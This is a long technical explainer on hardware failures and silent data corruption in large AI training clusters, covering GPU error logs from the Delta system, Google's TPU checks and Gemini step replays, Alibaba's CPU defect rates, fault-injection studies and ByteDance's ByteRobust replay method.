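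According to NVIDIA's *RAS Repair*, some Blackwell products can also swap out a whole memory channel after two row replacements in the same bank. On GPUs of the H100's generation, the tests run before a return can permanently switch off a faulty channel. This changes the measurements used in attestation, the signed evidence of a GPU's hardware and firmware. NVIDIA warns that older drivers treat the repair as a mismatch, so a repaired GPU can fail a security check even though nobody has tampered with it.

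### Which errors end the job

Keeping the GPU usable does not prevent the job from failing. The researchers attributed a job's failure to the GPU if an error appeared in the 20 seconds before the job ended.

| Error (Xid) | A100: jobs that failed | H100: jobs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Page fault (31) | 3,206 of 3,543 (90%) | 93 of 126 (74%) |
| NVLink (74) | 43 of 80 (54%) | – |
| Link to the power-management unit (122) | 40 of 41 (98%) | – |
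| GPU System Processor (119) | 31 of 31 | – |
| Contained memory error (94) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Double-bit memory error (48) | – | 5 of 5 |
| Row replacement failed (64) | – | 3 of 3 |
| Row replacement recorded (63) | – | 2 of 2 |

Apart from page faults and NVLink errors, nearly every error that reached a running job ended it. Some programs survive a page fault by skipping the affected training step. NVLink errors may do no harm if the job isn't using the affected link, and Delta's engineers regarded most of them as benign.

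Of about 1.4 million jobs, the team attributed 3,359 failures to GPU errors, roughly 2 percent of all failed jobs. Three quarters of Delta's jobs used a single GPU, so this share would be a poor guide to failures in a training run on thousands of GPUs.

The A100s logged 3,857 System Processor errors, but only 31 jobs encountered one. Many of the other errors probably came from GPUs that were idle or already broken and kept logging the same problem at intervals of more than five seconds. The rate of 401 errors per million GPU-hours therefore reflects logged messages more than breakdowns, and multiplying it by the size of a training cluster would greatly overestimate the number of failures.

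How much work an operator loses also depends on whether the contents of HBM survive. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) sorts the error codes by this criterion for systems that answer users' requests. After a page fault, the weights in memory remain usable, so the operator only needs to restart the program. After a double-bit error, a lost GPU, a System Processor error or even a contained memory error, the system treats the weights as lost and reloads them.

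### Spare capacity

Operators usually service a faulty server by letting its other jobs finish and then rebooting it. This took 0.88 hours on average for A100 servers and 2.2 hours for H100 servers, but one server was out for 23 hours after a System Processor error and another for 19 hours after a double-bit error. Cui and colleagues estimate that a server was available 99.4 percent of the time with A100s and 99.3 percent with H100s, or about nine and ten minutes of downtime a day, respectively.

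At 99.3 percent availability, about one of the 152 H100 servers is out of service at any moment, and occasionally several are out at once. A job that needs every GPU then has to wait unless there are enough spares to replace them. The researchers simulated a month-long job on all 608 H100s and found that it would need 31 spare GPUs, or 5 percent more, to have a full set 99.9 percent of the time. Cutting the recovery time to five minutes would reduce this to 2 percent. They estimated that 5 percent spare capacity would cost over $1 million a month for a cluster of 1,000 servers.

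The 5 percent is probably too high for GPU faults alone. The estimate assumes that every logged error takes a server out of service, but 95 percent of the H100 errors were page faults. In *From Detection to Recovery*, operators respond to a page fault by restarting the program on the same server. Without page faults, the same calculation gives an availability of about 99.97 percent, or 99.7 percent if every repair takes 19 hours. But a real cluster also needs spares for failed disks, network cards and switches, which the simulation left out.

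### What the logs contain

These rates exclude silent data corruption (SDC), which leaves no Xid. If the affected program runs to the end, the scheduler records the job as completed, so Delta's records can't be used to estimate the SDC rate or set an upper limit on it. A clean log is also weak evidence that a GPU is working correctly, since ECC missed the flipped bits in ByteDance's defective GPUs.

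Some crashes leave no Xid because the server locks up before the driver can write one. Delta's engineers recorded 27 such cases on A100 servers and nine on H100 servers. The paper calls these negligible because they are under half a percent of all errors, but the H100s logged only 27 System Processor and uncorrectable memory errors in total. If GPUs caused the nine lockups, a quarter of the serious H100 faults are missing from the logs.

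The study needed three kinds of records. The system logs supplied the Xid messages, the Slurm scheduler's database showed when and where each job ran and how it ended, and Nvidia's monitoring software recorded every minute how busy each GPU was. None of these records contains model weights, training data or intermediate results. The log line for a double-bit error, for example, gives the physical address of the fault but not the value stored there.

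The records contain information about users, including their email addresses, project names and the commands that started their jobs, so the team could not publish them in raw form. The team had no access to users' job scripts, so it guessed which jobs were machine learning from job names and other clues.

Delta copies its logs to central storage as they are written, so an analyst can do this kind of work without logging in to a GPU server. NVIDIA says the counts of replaced rows are also available through a management connection that bypasses the server's operating system. Zhu and colleagues could not get job records for the three supercomputers because of privacy rules, so they could measure memory errors across 10,693 GPUs but could not tell which programs those errors had stopped.

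## Google: faulty processor cores and replayed Gemini training steps

Delta's logs could not show silent data corruption (SDC), which Google had found in its ordinary servers several years earlier. A large data-analysis job started giving wrong answers after someone changed a low-level software library. The change itself was correct, but it made the servers run some rarely used instructions more often, and a small group of machines repeatedly executed those instructions incorrectly because their processors had manufacturing defects.

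*Cores that don't count*, a 2021 paper from Google, called a core that behaves this way "mercurial". Later work on SDC in data centres, including Google's work on its own AI models, often cites the paper alongside one from Meta published the same year.

### Mercurial cores

Google withheld its exact rates for business reasons but reported a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines, according to extracts in *Unreliability At Scale* (2021), a blog post about the two papers. The defect typically affects particular cores and not the whole chip, and it can appear long after installation. The extracts include these cases:

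- A storage system lost live data because a core corrupted its garbage collection, the process that clears out data no longer in use.
- Some database queries returned corrupt results or correct ones depending on which copy of the database, and so which core, handled them.
- The same bit position in pieces of text flipped again and again, which made a software bug an unlikely explanation.
- One core made a consistent mistake in AES, a standard encryption method. Data that it encrypted and then decrypted came back intact, but any other core that tried to decrypt the data got gibberish.

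The AES core would have passed a test that used the same core to check its results. Only checking those results on a second device or against a known correct answer could reveal the fault.

Google's researchers suggest several reasons why the industry noticed these defects so late, such as larger fleets and fewer software bugs to mask them. They think the main reasons are smaller circuits and more complicated designs, which chip makers cannot test fully.

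Finding the right tests is even harder for a company that buys its processors. *SiliFuzz* (Serebryany, Lifantsev and colleagues, 2021) describes how Google tried to find them with fuzzing, which means feeding a system huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Google did not have the CPU's design files, so it could not steer the fuzzing by watching which parts of the design each input reached. Instead, it fuzzed software stand-ins for the processor and ran the resulting programs on real chips.

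### Alibaba's count

Google withheld its exact figures, but Alibaba later published its own. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of more than a million CPUs over 32 months, using 633 test programs from the chip maker. The tests found 3.61 faulty processors per 10,000, or about one in 2,800.

| When the test took place | Faulty CPUs per 10,000 |
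|---|---|
| On delivery from the factory | 0.776 |
| On delivery to the data centre | 0.180 |
| When a machine received a new operating system before production | 2.306 |
| Regular tests in production | 0.348 |
| Total | 3.61 |

Testing before production found 90 percent of the faulty processors, most of them at the third stage. This may be partly because Alibaba had been deploying these processors since 2017 but started the tests only in 2021, so some machines may not have been tested until they got a new operating system.

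Alibaba's rate of 3.61 faulty CPUs per 10,000 is about a third of Meta's one in a thousand. If each server holds two CPUs, Alibaba's rate is about seven faulty processors per 10,000 machines, which is close to Google's. All three figures measure the share of devices that are faulty, not how often errors occur. Wang and colleagues also found SDC that the 633 programs missed, so Alibaba's true share is probably higher.

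The differences between chip designs were much larger. Of nine designs, the best had 0.082 faulty processors per 10,000 and the worst had 9.29, and newer designs were no better than older ones. Because rates varied more than a hundredfold among CPUs from a single manufacturer, an average for CPUs is weak evidence about GPUs or other AI chips.

In about half of the faulty processors, every core was defective, though some cores failed several orders of magnitude more often than others. Google had considered it unlikely that one chip would have several defective cores. Wang and colleagues think their tests were better at catching faults in how cores share data.

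### Silent errors in Gemini's training

Google trains its Gemini models on Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), its own AI chips, which do the work GPUs do elsewhere. In *Architectures for the AI Era*, a talk on these chips, Jouppi (2025) argues that an outright failure is better than SDC, because engineers who know about an error can restart from a checkpoint. But detecting errors is expensive. Tandem's NonStop computers, his example of a thorough solution, duplicated all computation and storage.

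Google's first technical report on the models, *Gemini* (2023), covers training on TPU v4 chips in several data centres. It describes SDC as extremely rare but expects it to affect training "every week or two" at that scale. This is an expectation, although Zheng and colleagues later cited it as something Google observes. The report names three countermeasures:

- **Deterministic replay.** Engineers run a calculation again on the same inputs and compare the results bit for bit, as Meta does in its deterministic training.
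- **Scanners on idle machines.** Test programs look for defective chips while they have no other work, much as Meta's Fleetscanner does.
- **Hot standbys.** Google kept some healthy chips in reserve. Optical switches connect the TPUs in blocks of 64 and can rearrange the blocks in about 10 seconds, so a spare block can quickly replace one with a faulty chip.

Google made its whole training system deterministic, while Meta's version is a test outside the main job. According to the report, this also helped engineers find the causes of other problems while developing Gemini Ultra, the largest model.

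Google's figure of roughly one event every one to two weeks is close to Meta's one SDC interruption every nine days, but comparing the hardware requires a rate per chip-hour. Google does not give the number of chips, describing only "a large fleet" made up of "SuperPods" of 4,096 chips each. Two SuperPods with a few blocks in reserve would have about 8,000 working chips, and one event a week would then be 0.74 per million chip-hours. Ten SuperPods with one event every two weeks would give 0.07. Meta's rate for Llama 3, 0.28, falls between the two, so Google's figure does not show whether TPUs are more or less prone to silent errors than Meta's GPUs.

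The report also does not define what counts as an event. The online technical notes page *silent data corruption* points out that Google did not explain exactly how it detects SDC, or whether it catches every case or only errors in the high-order bits, which change a number the most.

### Rerunning suspicious steps

*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a later generation of models, which Google trained on several 8,960-chip pods of TPU v5p in more than one data centre. In earlier large runs, training could stop for many hours while engineers looked for a machine with SDC. They then had to repeat many steps that might have been corrupted.

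In the newer system, software monitors numerical measurements of the training and immediately repeats any step that looks suspicious. It also compares checksums of each chip's intermediate results to locate the fault. The report does not explain the comparison further, but a made-up example with three chips shows why the results must be intermediate. Each number stands for a checksum.

| | Chip A | Chip B | Chip C |
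|---|---|---|---|
| First run, before the chips average their gradients | 51 | 17 | 88 |
| Replay, before averaging | 51 | 62 | 88 |
| First run, after averaging | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Replay, after averaging | 73 | 73 | 73 |

After averaging, all three chips hold a different result from the first time, so any of them could be at fault, but before averaging, only chip B's result has changed. The engineers can remove B without knowing which of its two results was right.

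Google replayed about 0.25 percent of steps, and 6 percent of those replays involved actual hardware corruption. In 100,000 steps, that would be 250 replays and 15 corrupted steps, or one in about 6,700 steps. The other 235 replays would be false alarms, but they add little work because each repeats only one step. They are also useful because a replay that gives the same bits suggests that the odd measurement came from the data or the model. When a chip begins to produce intermittent errors, Google identifies it within a few minutes and excludes it from the job.

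Two kinds of fault could still escape detection. If the replay gives each chip the same work as before, a chip that makes the same error both times will produce matching checksums, just as the AES core's results were consistent with each other. An error that does not disturb the measurements never triggers a replay. Wang and colleagues found that faulty CPUs mostly flipped bits in the fraction of a floating-point number, which changes its value only slightly. If TPUs behave similarly, many errors would be too small to trigger a replay.

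The figure of one step in 6,700 therefore covers only the corruption that Google noticed. Google could estimate the rest by replaying randomly chosen steps on other chips, as Meta does with its shadow machines, but it has published no such estimate.

Corrupted steps were probably more frequent in the later Gemini run than the one event every week or two estimated in the first report. One corrupted step in 6,700 would match that estimate only if each step lasted about 90 seconds to three minutes, and steps in large training runs are usually much shorter. But the later run used different chips and possibly more of them, and a single bad TPU may corrupt several steps before the system removes it. Like the weekly estimate, the later figure cannot be converted to chip-hours, partly because Google has not published the length of a step.

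### A check inside the training job

Google can do all this during training because it controls the chips, the software and the job. One Python program directs every TPU and monitors the whole system. It tracks the training measurements, checks for slow machines and runs operations on individual TPUs to trace SDC.

A replay requires the weights and the batch of training data as they were at the start of the step. The job already has both, so nobody has to copy them to a separate test machine or open a debugger on a chip that holds them. Engineers can work from the checksums, which are far too short for anyone to reconstruct the weights from them. A company that only rented out the hardware could scan idle machines but could not replay a customer's training step without the customer's cooperation.

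### Self-tests in newer TPUs

Earlier TPUs relied on software to find silent errors. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes two features built into the Ironwood chip, the 2025 generation, for finding them.

A self-test engine sits inside the matrix unit, the part of the chip that multiplies blocks of numbers. It runs test calculations at the factory, during the first trials in the data centre and later in the chip's working life. The factory runs are meant to catch faulty chips that pass the usual structural tests, which check the circuits without running real calculations. The later runs are meant to catch chips that have developed a flaw in use.

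The other feature checks real work in the vector unit, which handles most calculations other than matrix multiplication. This unit has many parallel lanes, each with its own arithmetic circuits. A TPU instruction has slots for several operations at once, and some slots are often empty. The hardware picks instructions at random and uses their empty slots to repeat an odd-numbered lane's operation on an even-numbered lane. If the answers differ, one of the two lanes is faulty. Because the second answer comes from a different circuit, the check can also catch a lane that makes the same mistake every time.

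The repeated operations do not slow the program down, and Jouppi and colleagues call the extra power negligible. Google uses the feature across its production fleet, where it has "consistently identified defective units that evaded all other screening methods". The paper gives no count, but this statement is the best public evidence that Google's other methods miss defective chips. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on an older generation without this hardware, so some defective chips may well have gone unnoticed.

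The live check does not cover the matrix unit, which does most of a language model's arithmetic. The chip relies on the self-test for that unit.

Once Google finds a bad chip, the optical switches take it out of production for repair. A full Ironwood system has 9,216 chips in 144 blocks. Four jobs of 2,048 chips each would use 128 blocks and leave 16 as spares. ServeTheHome's report on a 2026 talk about the next generation describes a similar routine in which the system drops the bad chip, allocates a spare and restores the job from a checkpoint.

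### The missing fault rate

Google has not published the number of chips in its Gemini runs, the share of its TPUs that are defective or the share of silent errors that its checks miss. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, a 2025 paper from Google, gives the closest figure to a defect rate. For every type of computing chip in data centres, it puts the number of defective chips that escape factory tests at ten or more times the industry's targets.

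Google prefers to report TPU reliability for whole clusters, and Google Cloud argues that the reliability of individual machines is the wrong measure for large AI jobs. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* gives a target of over 97 percent "goodput", the share of time spent on useful computation.

Goodput is a poor guide to SDC because time spent on a corrupted step counts as useful if nobody notices the error. Published figures also differ in what they include. The first Gemini report gives 97 percent, counting only new, useful steps. Jouppi and colleagues give 93 percent for Gemini 2.5, which matches the share of time the TPUs spent computing. But about 4.5 percent of the computed steps were replays or rollbacks for debugging the model, and excluding them lowers the figure to about 89 percent.

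## Amazon and Harvard: what a faulty node does to a model in training

We can estimate from Google's figures how often a chip corrupts a training step, but not what would happen to the model if nobody repeated the step. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* by training models on machines with real defects. Ma was at Harvard and the other three authors were at Amazon. They used 15 nodes (servers with their AI chips) that a cloud platform had taken out of service because of silent data corruption (SDC). The paper doesn't name the platform or the chips, which may be Amazon's own design rather than GPUs.

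The platform tests each node after installing it and again whenever a customer returns it. The tests put the chips and their connections under heavy load and include a short training run whose results must match stored correct values. The platform cannot test a node while a customer is using it, so a node in a large training run may go months without a test. Some of the 15 nodes passed at first and failed only after being used in training. The sample excludes defective nodes that pass these tests and therefore stay in service.

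### Keeping a faulty node in step with a healthy one

The researchers paired each faulty node with a healthy one and trained the same model on both with the same data. The XLA compiler fixed the order of every operation so that all healthy nodes produced bit-for-bit identical results. Any difference within a pair therefore had to come from the faulty node.

One wrong number affects every later result that depends on it, so a simple comparison of the two nodes soon cannot separate new errors from the effects of old ones. The researchers solved this by repeatedly overwriting the faulty node's data with the healthy node's.

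Their model had the design of Meta's Llama 3 8B, with half the layers in the first experiment. Each layer has two submodules: an attention block, which lets the model draw on other words in the text, and a feed-forward block, which processes each word separately. A training step starts with a forward pass, which produces predictions, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients. A program called the optimizer then uses the gradients to change the weights. The researchers measured errors at three levels:

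1. For a single submodule, they compared the two nodes' outputs after every block and replaced the faulty output before the next block began.
2. For a single optimizer step, they let errors build up through the step, compared the gradients, and then copied the healthy node's new weights to the faulty node.
3. For a whole training period, they copied nothing and let the two models develop separately.

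In the first experiment, 12 of the 15 nodes made errors, at very different rates. On Node 11, 2.9 percent of the values in the forward pass of the attention blocks were wrong. Node 15 made errors only in the backward pass of the feed-forward blocks, in about 7 values per quadrillion. Errors often came in bursts, separated by long stretches without any.

The size of the errors varied just as much. At Node 10's worst point, the wrong values in an attention block were off by an average of 1,120 times the correct value, while Node 15's were never off by more than about 2 percent on average. Node 9's errors reached nearly 10 trillion times the correct value in the backward pass. This figure probably overstates the damage, since even a small error is enormous relative to a correct value close to zero.

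For the second level, the researchers calculated

gradient error = ‖*g′* − *g*‖ / ‖*g*‖,

where *g* is the healthy node's gradient, *g′* is the faulty node's, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers treated as a vector. If the correct gradient were (3, 4), with length 5, and the faulty node computed (3, 4.2), the error would be 0.2 / 5, or 4 percent. The worst error on any node at any step was 5.1 percent, on Node 11. Most nodes stayed below 2 percent.

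All 15 nodes made errors in the second experiment, including the three that had made none in the first. Node 14, which had rarely made an error in the first, had a wrong gradient at every step. Ma and colleagues think the constant copying in the first experiment left the chips partly idle, and that the chips make fewer errors under a lighter load. Close monitoring can therefore suppress the fault that engineers are looking for.

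### The same loss with different weights

When the researchers stopped copying and trained for 2,500 steps, the loss on every faulty node looked the same as on the healthy one, but the weights moved steadily away from the healthy node's. Node 13's weights matched exactly until step 450, then drifted too. Most nodes drifted at similar rates, even though some made errors millions of times as often as others. The researchers infer that an error only pushes training onto a different path, and that training itself then widens the gap.

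This is possible because many different sets of weights make equally good predictions. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, *a* and *b*, and the right answer is always six times the input. Then *a* = 2 and *b* = 3 gives a loss of zero, but so does any other pair whose product is six, such as *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 4. If a faulty chip pushes the model from the first pair towards the second, training will bring the product back to six but won't necessarily restore the original weights. The loss will look normal again because it measures only the quality of the predictions.

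A different model is not necessarily a worse one. To find out whether quality suffered, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a finished language model, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower task. With 15 faulty nodes, this made 90 runs:

- 28 runs produced models that gave the same test answers as the healthy node's model.
- 60 runs produced models that gave some different answers but had similar accuracy. The largest drop was under 3 percentage points.
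- 2 runs produced models that got every question wrong.

Changing only the order of the training data on a healthy node also changes the model's answers. On a set of mathematics questions, reordering changed 57 percent of the answers, while the faulty nodes changed at most 42 percent. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, reordering changed 15 percent of the answers, but six faulty nodes changed more, up to 21 percent, though none of the models trained on those six scored below the one trained on the healthy node.

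Both failed runs were on Node 6, one using the reading-comprehension dataset CosmosQA and the other using RACE. Guessing among four choices would score about 25 percent, so a score of zero suggests the models no longer gave usable answers. On CosmosQA, the loss jumped near the end of the run. Nodes 4 and 7 had similar jumps earlier in their runs, and their models recovered.

The error rates would not have singled out Node 6, as this selection of nodes shows:

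| Node | Wrong values per billion (attention, forward pass) | Worst gradient error | Six fine-tuning runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 28.9 million | 5.1% | All normal |
| 10 | 4.8 million | 1.0% | All normal |
| 9 | 11,000 | 1.7% | All normal |
| 6 | 1.7 | 0.4% | Two failed |
| 14 | 0.06 | 3.7% | All normal |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2% | Same answers as healthy node |

An operator who removed only the nodes with the most errors would have kept the one that ruined two models. However, any test of the finished models would have revealed the damage. These runs did not clearly produce the more worrying outcome, a moderately worse model with a normal loss.

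Much larger runs could turn out differently. Each model trained entirely on one faulty node, whereas averaging with a thousand healthy machines would make each error about a thousand times smaller. But the runs lasted only 2,500 steps, and Ma and colleagues suggest that longer training or a bigger model might have produced loss spikes in pre-training too. They had no physical access to the nodes, so they could not trace the errors to particular components.

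### Recomputing a suspicious step

Defective nodes are hard to obtain, and researchers cannot choose when a node makes errors, so Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) simulated the faults in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*. They trained LLaMA models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights on a single Nvidia L40S GPU. Their software flipped a chosen bit in a number just before a matrix-multiply instruction used it, and restored the bit afterwards.

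The numbers were in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set a number's scale and seven fraction bits that set its exact value. In the first test, flips in the three highest exponent bits led to NaNs, and flips in the next two raised the loss. Flips in the other 11 bits had no measurable effect on the loss.

Faults in the forward pass mostly did little lasting harm. Some faults in the backward pass raised the length of the gradient from about 2 to between 100 and 10¹⁹. Training programs usually control such jumps by clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit. With a limit of 1, a gradient of length 100 is multiplied by 1/100. If the length becomes infinite, the multiplier is zero, and the whole step's gradient disappears. The researchers warn that one GPU in a large job could waste a step for thousands of others this way, though they did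 not test it.

Frequent faults did much more damage than rare ones. After 1,000 steps, the smallest model had a loss of 4.30 without faults, 4.33 with a fault in one step out of 100, 4.77 with a fault in one step out of 10, and 7.38 with a fault in every step.

The proposed remedy is to recompute a step if the optimizer is about to make an unusual change to the weights. The program calculates the typical size of the change in each group of weights and takes the largest. It then recomputes the step if

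jump in that size since the previous step > *μ* / (*α* × √*ΔG*),

where *μ* is the average jump early in training, *ΔG* is the increase in the gradient's length, and *α* sets the sensitivity. The researchers used *α* = 0.05. If the gradient's length rises by 1, the jump has to be more than 20 times the average to trigger a recomputation. If it rises by 100, twice the average is enough. An infinite or NaN gradient always triggers one.

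The table shows the loss after 10,000 steps, with a fault about every 100 steps that lasted one to five steps.

| Model size | No faults | Faults | Faults and recomputation | Extra time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 | 1.0% |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 | 0.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 | 0.6% |

Without recomputation, each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. If the same held for Gemini 2.5, where Google noticed one corrupted step in about 6,700, the faults would waste around half a percent of the run, and the detector takes about as much time. Its main benefit in a large run would therefore be to avoid long searches for the fault and returns to old checkpoints, or to catch the rare fault that would ruin a model.

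### Errors that fade and errors that last

A large jump in the loss is not always the most harmful result of a fault. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, injected faults into different parts of two small language models and compared the largest change in the loss with the change that remained at the end. In 1 percent of the steps, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 values.

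The results depended on which part of the attention block the researchers corrupted. Attention compares a "query" from one word with "keys" from other words to decide how much of each word's content, its "value", to use. Faults in the values caused large jumps in the loss that faded over later steps. Faults in the queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but left the largest differences at the end of training.

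One reason is that attention converts the query-key scores into shares that add up to one. Even a huge error in a score can only change how the shares are divided, so the output may look ordinary. But the model then learns from the wrong words, which affects the update to its weights. The location of the fault mattered much less in the backward pass.

Xia and colleagues combine three defences:

- The program computes the queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results.
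- It checks whether the numbers passing through selected layers grow unusually fast on one GPU compared with the others. If this check or the fingerprint comparison fails, the program repeats the step.
- It multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass and divides the gradients by the same factor afterwards.

The multiplication makes bit flips less dangerous because a flip that would have enlarged a gradient can shrink it instead, and a gradient near zero does far less harm than one that outweighs all the others. For example, a gradient of 2⁻²⁰ has the exponent code 107 in bfloat16, or 01101011 in binary. Flipping the fourth bit from the left turns a 0 into a 1 and makes the gradient 65,536 times too large. After multiplication by 2¹⁵, the code is 122, or 01111010, and the same flip makes the gradient 65,536 times too small.

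The researchers tested the defences on two larger models, with faults in almost every step. The table shows how much higher perplexity (a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word) was than in a run without faults.

| Protection | Llama 3.2-1B: 10 / 100,000 wrong values | Qwen3-0.6B: 10 / 100,000 wrong values | Extra time (Llama / Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.04 / training broke down | 5.43 / training broke down | – |
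| Altenbernd and colleagues' detector | 2.49 / 1.25 | 3.24 / 1.14 | 12.1% / 11.2% |
| TrainSDC | 0.00 / 0.17 | 0.00 / 0.18 | 1.7% / 6.8% |

The older detector did better on the larger faults, probably because they caused bigger jumps. Its overhead here is more than ten times what Altenbernd and colleagues measured, so the time comparison may partly reflect how Xia's team implemented the detector.

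TrainSDC's check for unusual growth caught only 35 percent of the 10-value faults on Llama and 15 percent on Qwen. Multiplying the loss provided most of the protection against these small faults. On its own, it cut the increase in perplexity to 0.07 on Llama and 0.25 on Qwen, but it failed against the larger faults.

### How real defects differ from random flips

These remedies work against the faults the researchers chose to inject. The gate-level simulation by Tung and colleagues gives a better idea of what a defective GPU produces. The team ran 63 small test programs for over three million hours of simulator time and collected about 600 million wrong values.

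About half of these were zeros, and of those that looked like ordinary numbers, fewer than 40 percent had just one flipped bit. The wrong values also tended to appear at regular intervals in memory, such as every 4th, 8th or 16th address, because one damaged circuit serves many parallel calculations in turn. To make experiments more realistic, the team proposes an injection method that draws the error type, the flipped bits and the spacing from these measurements. The simulation covered only wires stuck at 0 or 1, not circuits that are slightly too slow, and the test programs were much simpler than a training run.

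If four of a bfloat16 number's 16 bits flip at random, there is a 96 percent chance that at least one is an exponent bit, but in the simulated GPU exponent bits were the least likely to change. Altenbernd and colleagues chose exponent bits for their main test. Neither team injected zeros. Their injected faults were also more severe than those on the real nodes in Ma and colleagues' experiment, where the gradient was never off by more than 5.1 percent. Both teams' results are therefore better read as stress tests than as estimates of the damage a typical defective chip would do.

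Tyagi and colleagues tested more realistic faults by replaying error patterns from a simulated H100 in 7,664 training runs of GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model. Depending on the number format and model size, 57 to 76 percent of the runs ended with normal perplexity. Faults were harmless when they occurred in up to 1 percent of steps and caused damage at 5 percent and above. This roughly agrees with Altenbernd and colleagues' results.

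The two studies differ on where faults are most dangerous. With the replayed patterns, faults in the forward pass were among the most damaging and often crashed the run. Faults in the weight gradients did little harm, partly because averaging across 16 GPUs diluted them. One likely reason for the difference is that a real defect can corrupt a whole group of values at once, while Altenbernd's team flipped a single bit in each number. A designer who relied on random bit flips might protect the wrong part of the calculation.

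Some of the GPT-2 models also did slightly worse on language tests even though their loss looked normal. Ma and colleagues saw no clear sign of this in their fine-tuned models. Determining whether faulty hardware or chance caused the lower scores would require comparing the models with several trained on healthy hardware, each with the data in a different order.

Injected faults differ most from real ones when a step is recomputed. Altenbernd's and Xia's teams both switched the faults off while repeating a step, so the second result was always right. A permanent defect may cause the same error again if the repeated work runs on the same circuit, as with Google's replays. Altenbernd and colleagues expect the GPU to assign the work differently the second time, but they did not test this on a defective chip. Their detector looks for sudden changes, so it could miss a chip that makes similar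 errors at every step.

Repeating the work on a different machine avoids both problems. Ma and colleagues had tried a check that takes less computation, a checksum on each matrix multiplication, but it regularly flagged errors on only one of their nodes. They suggest something like Meta's shadow machines, in which one spare repeats another machine's gradient calculation at each step. In a job with 1,000 machines that each hold the full model, this would add 0.1 percent to the hardware and check each machine about once every 1,000 steps. The spare would soon catch a node that errs at every step, but one like Node 13, which ran for 450 steps without an error, could pass several checks first. The spare would also need a full copy of the weights.

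## ByteDance: finding the faulty GPU by replaying the job

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, has found many GPUs with silent data corruption (SDC) that Nvidia's diagnostics and standard stress tests had missed. It looks for them by rerunning part of the real training job and comparing the results bit for bit. Google does much the same with its TPUs but has published few details. ByteDance has described its method step by step and compared it with other tests on GPUs with known defects.

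### Three months of failures

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) describes ByteRobust, the system that monitors and restarts the company's training jobs. In three months, ByteDance recorded 55,365 incidents across 778,135 jobs. The engineers call a failure explicit if an error message or exit code points to the cause, and implicit if the job hangs, slows down or produces strange numbers without any such clue.

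| Type | Symptom | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | CUDA error | 19,968 | 36.1% |
| Explicit | Host processor overloaded or host out of memory | 11,662 | 21.1% |
| Explicit | Disk or file storage problem | 5,082 | 9.2% |
| Explicit | Network error | 1,599 | 2.9% |
| Explicit | GPU memory error or GPU unavailable | 264 | 0.5% |
| Explicit | Other | 1,112 | 2.0% |
| Implicit | Job hang | 5,506 | 9.9% |
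| Implicit | Slowdown | 442 | 0.8% |
| Implicit | NaN | 148 | 0.3% |
| Manual restart | Change to code or data | 9,582 | 17.3% |

CUDA is Nvidia's software for running programs on GPUs, and a CUDA error can come from either faulty hardware or a bug.

Ninety percent of the 6,096 implicit failures were hangs. The total is not a count of silent errors, although Zheng and colleagues later cited it when discussing how often hardware fails in large training runs. NaNs are the symptom closest to SDC, but bad data or a bug can also cause them. In one month of jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, engineers traced three NaN incidents to the infrastructure and one to the user's code. Of 62 illegal memory accesses, which look like programming mistakes, 21 came from the infrastructure.

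The table cannot be converted to a rate per GPU-hour because the paper does not report how many GPUs the jobs used. The paper does include failure counts for two large jobs on a 9,600-GPU cluster. If each job used the whole cluster, the first had about 7 failures per million GPU-hours over three months and the second about 14 over one month. Meta's rates were 19.7 for Llama 3 and 12.0 for its newer job. ByteDance's counts include bugs in the training code but seem to leave out failures that a simple restart fixed, so its true rates were probably higher.

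### Replaying a job on two groupings of machines

ByteRobust tries cheap remedies first:

1. If a live check points to one machine, for example because a GPU has disappeared, ByteRobust removes that machine.
2. If the cause is unclear, it stops the job and runs tests, including Nvidia's Extended Utility Diagnostics (EUD).
3. If every test passes, it restarts the job in case the fault was temporary.
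4. If the job fails again, it undoes recent changes to the training code.
5. If that does not help either, it replays the job on small groups of machines.

In 19 jobs that each ran on at least 9,600 GPUs, running live checks and removing suspect hardware fixed 33 percent of failures. Restarting the job fixed 23 percent, and undoing code changes fixed 9 percent. Only 1.2 percent of failures needed a replay.

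After a NaN, ByteRobust runs an extra test before it restarts anything. Every machine trains a reference model for one step, with preset weights and a fixed input, and ByteRobust looks for machines whose output differs. This test does not need the real model's weights, but it can miss a GPU that fails only on the real job's numbers.

A large model is usually split across several machines in a pipeline, in which each machine holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next. A cluster runs many copies of this pipeline on different data. To match this setup in the replay, ByteRobust makes each group of machines large enough to hold a whole pipeline. It shortens the model by removing layers and runs it on all the groups at once, then regroups the machines and runs it again.

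Wan and colleagues illustrate this with 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. Machine 13 is faulty. The groups that fail are in bold.

| Group | Machines in the first replay | Machines in the second replay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 6, 12, 18 |
| 1 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | **1, 7, 13, 19** |
| 2 | 8, 9, 10, 11 | 2, 8, 14, 20 |
| 3 | **12, 13, 14, 15** | 3, 9, 15, 21 |
| 4 | 16, 17, 18, 19 | 4, 10, 16, 22 |
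| 5 | 20, 21, 22, 23 | 5, 11, 17, 23 |

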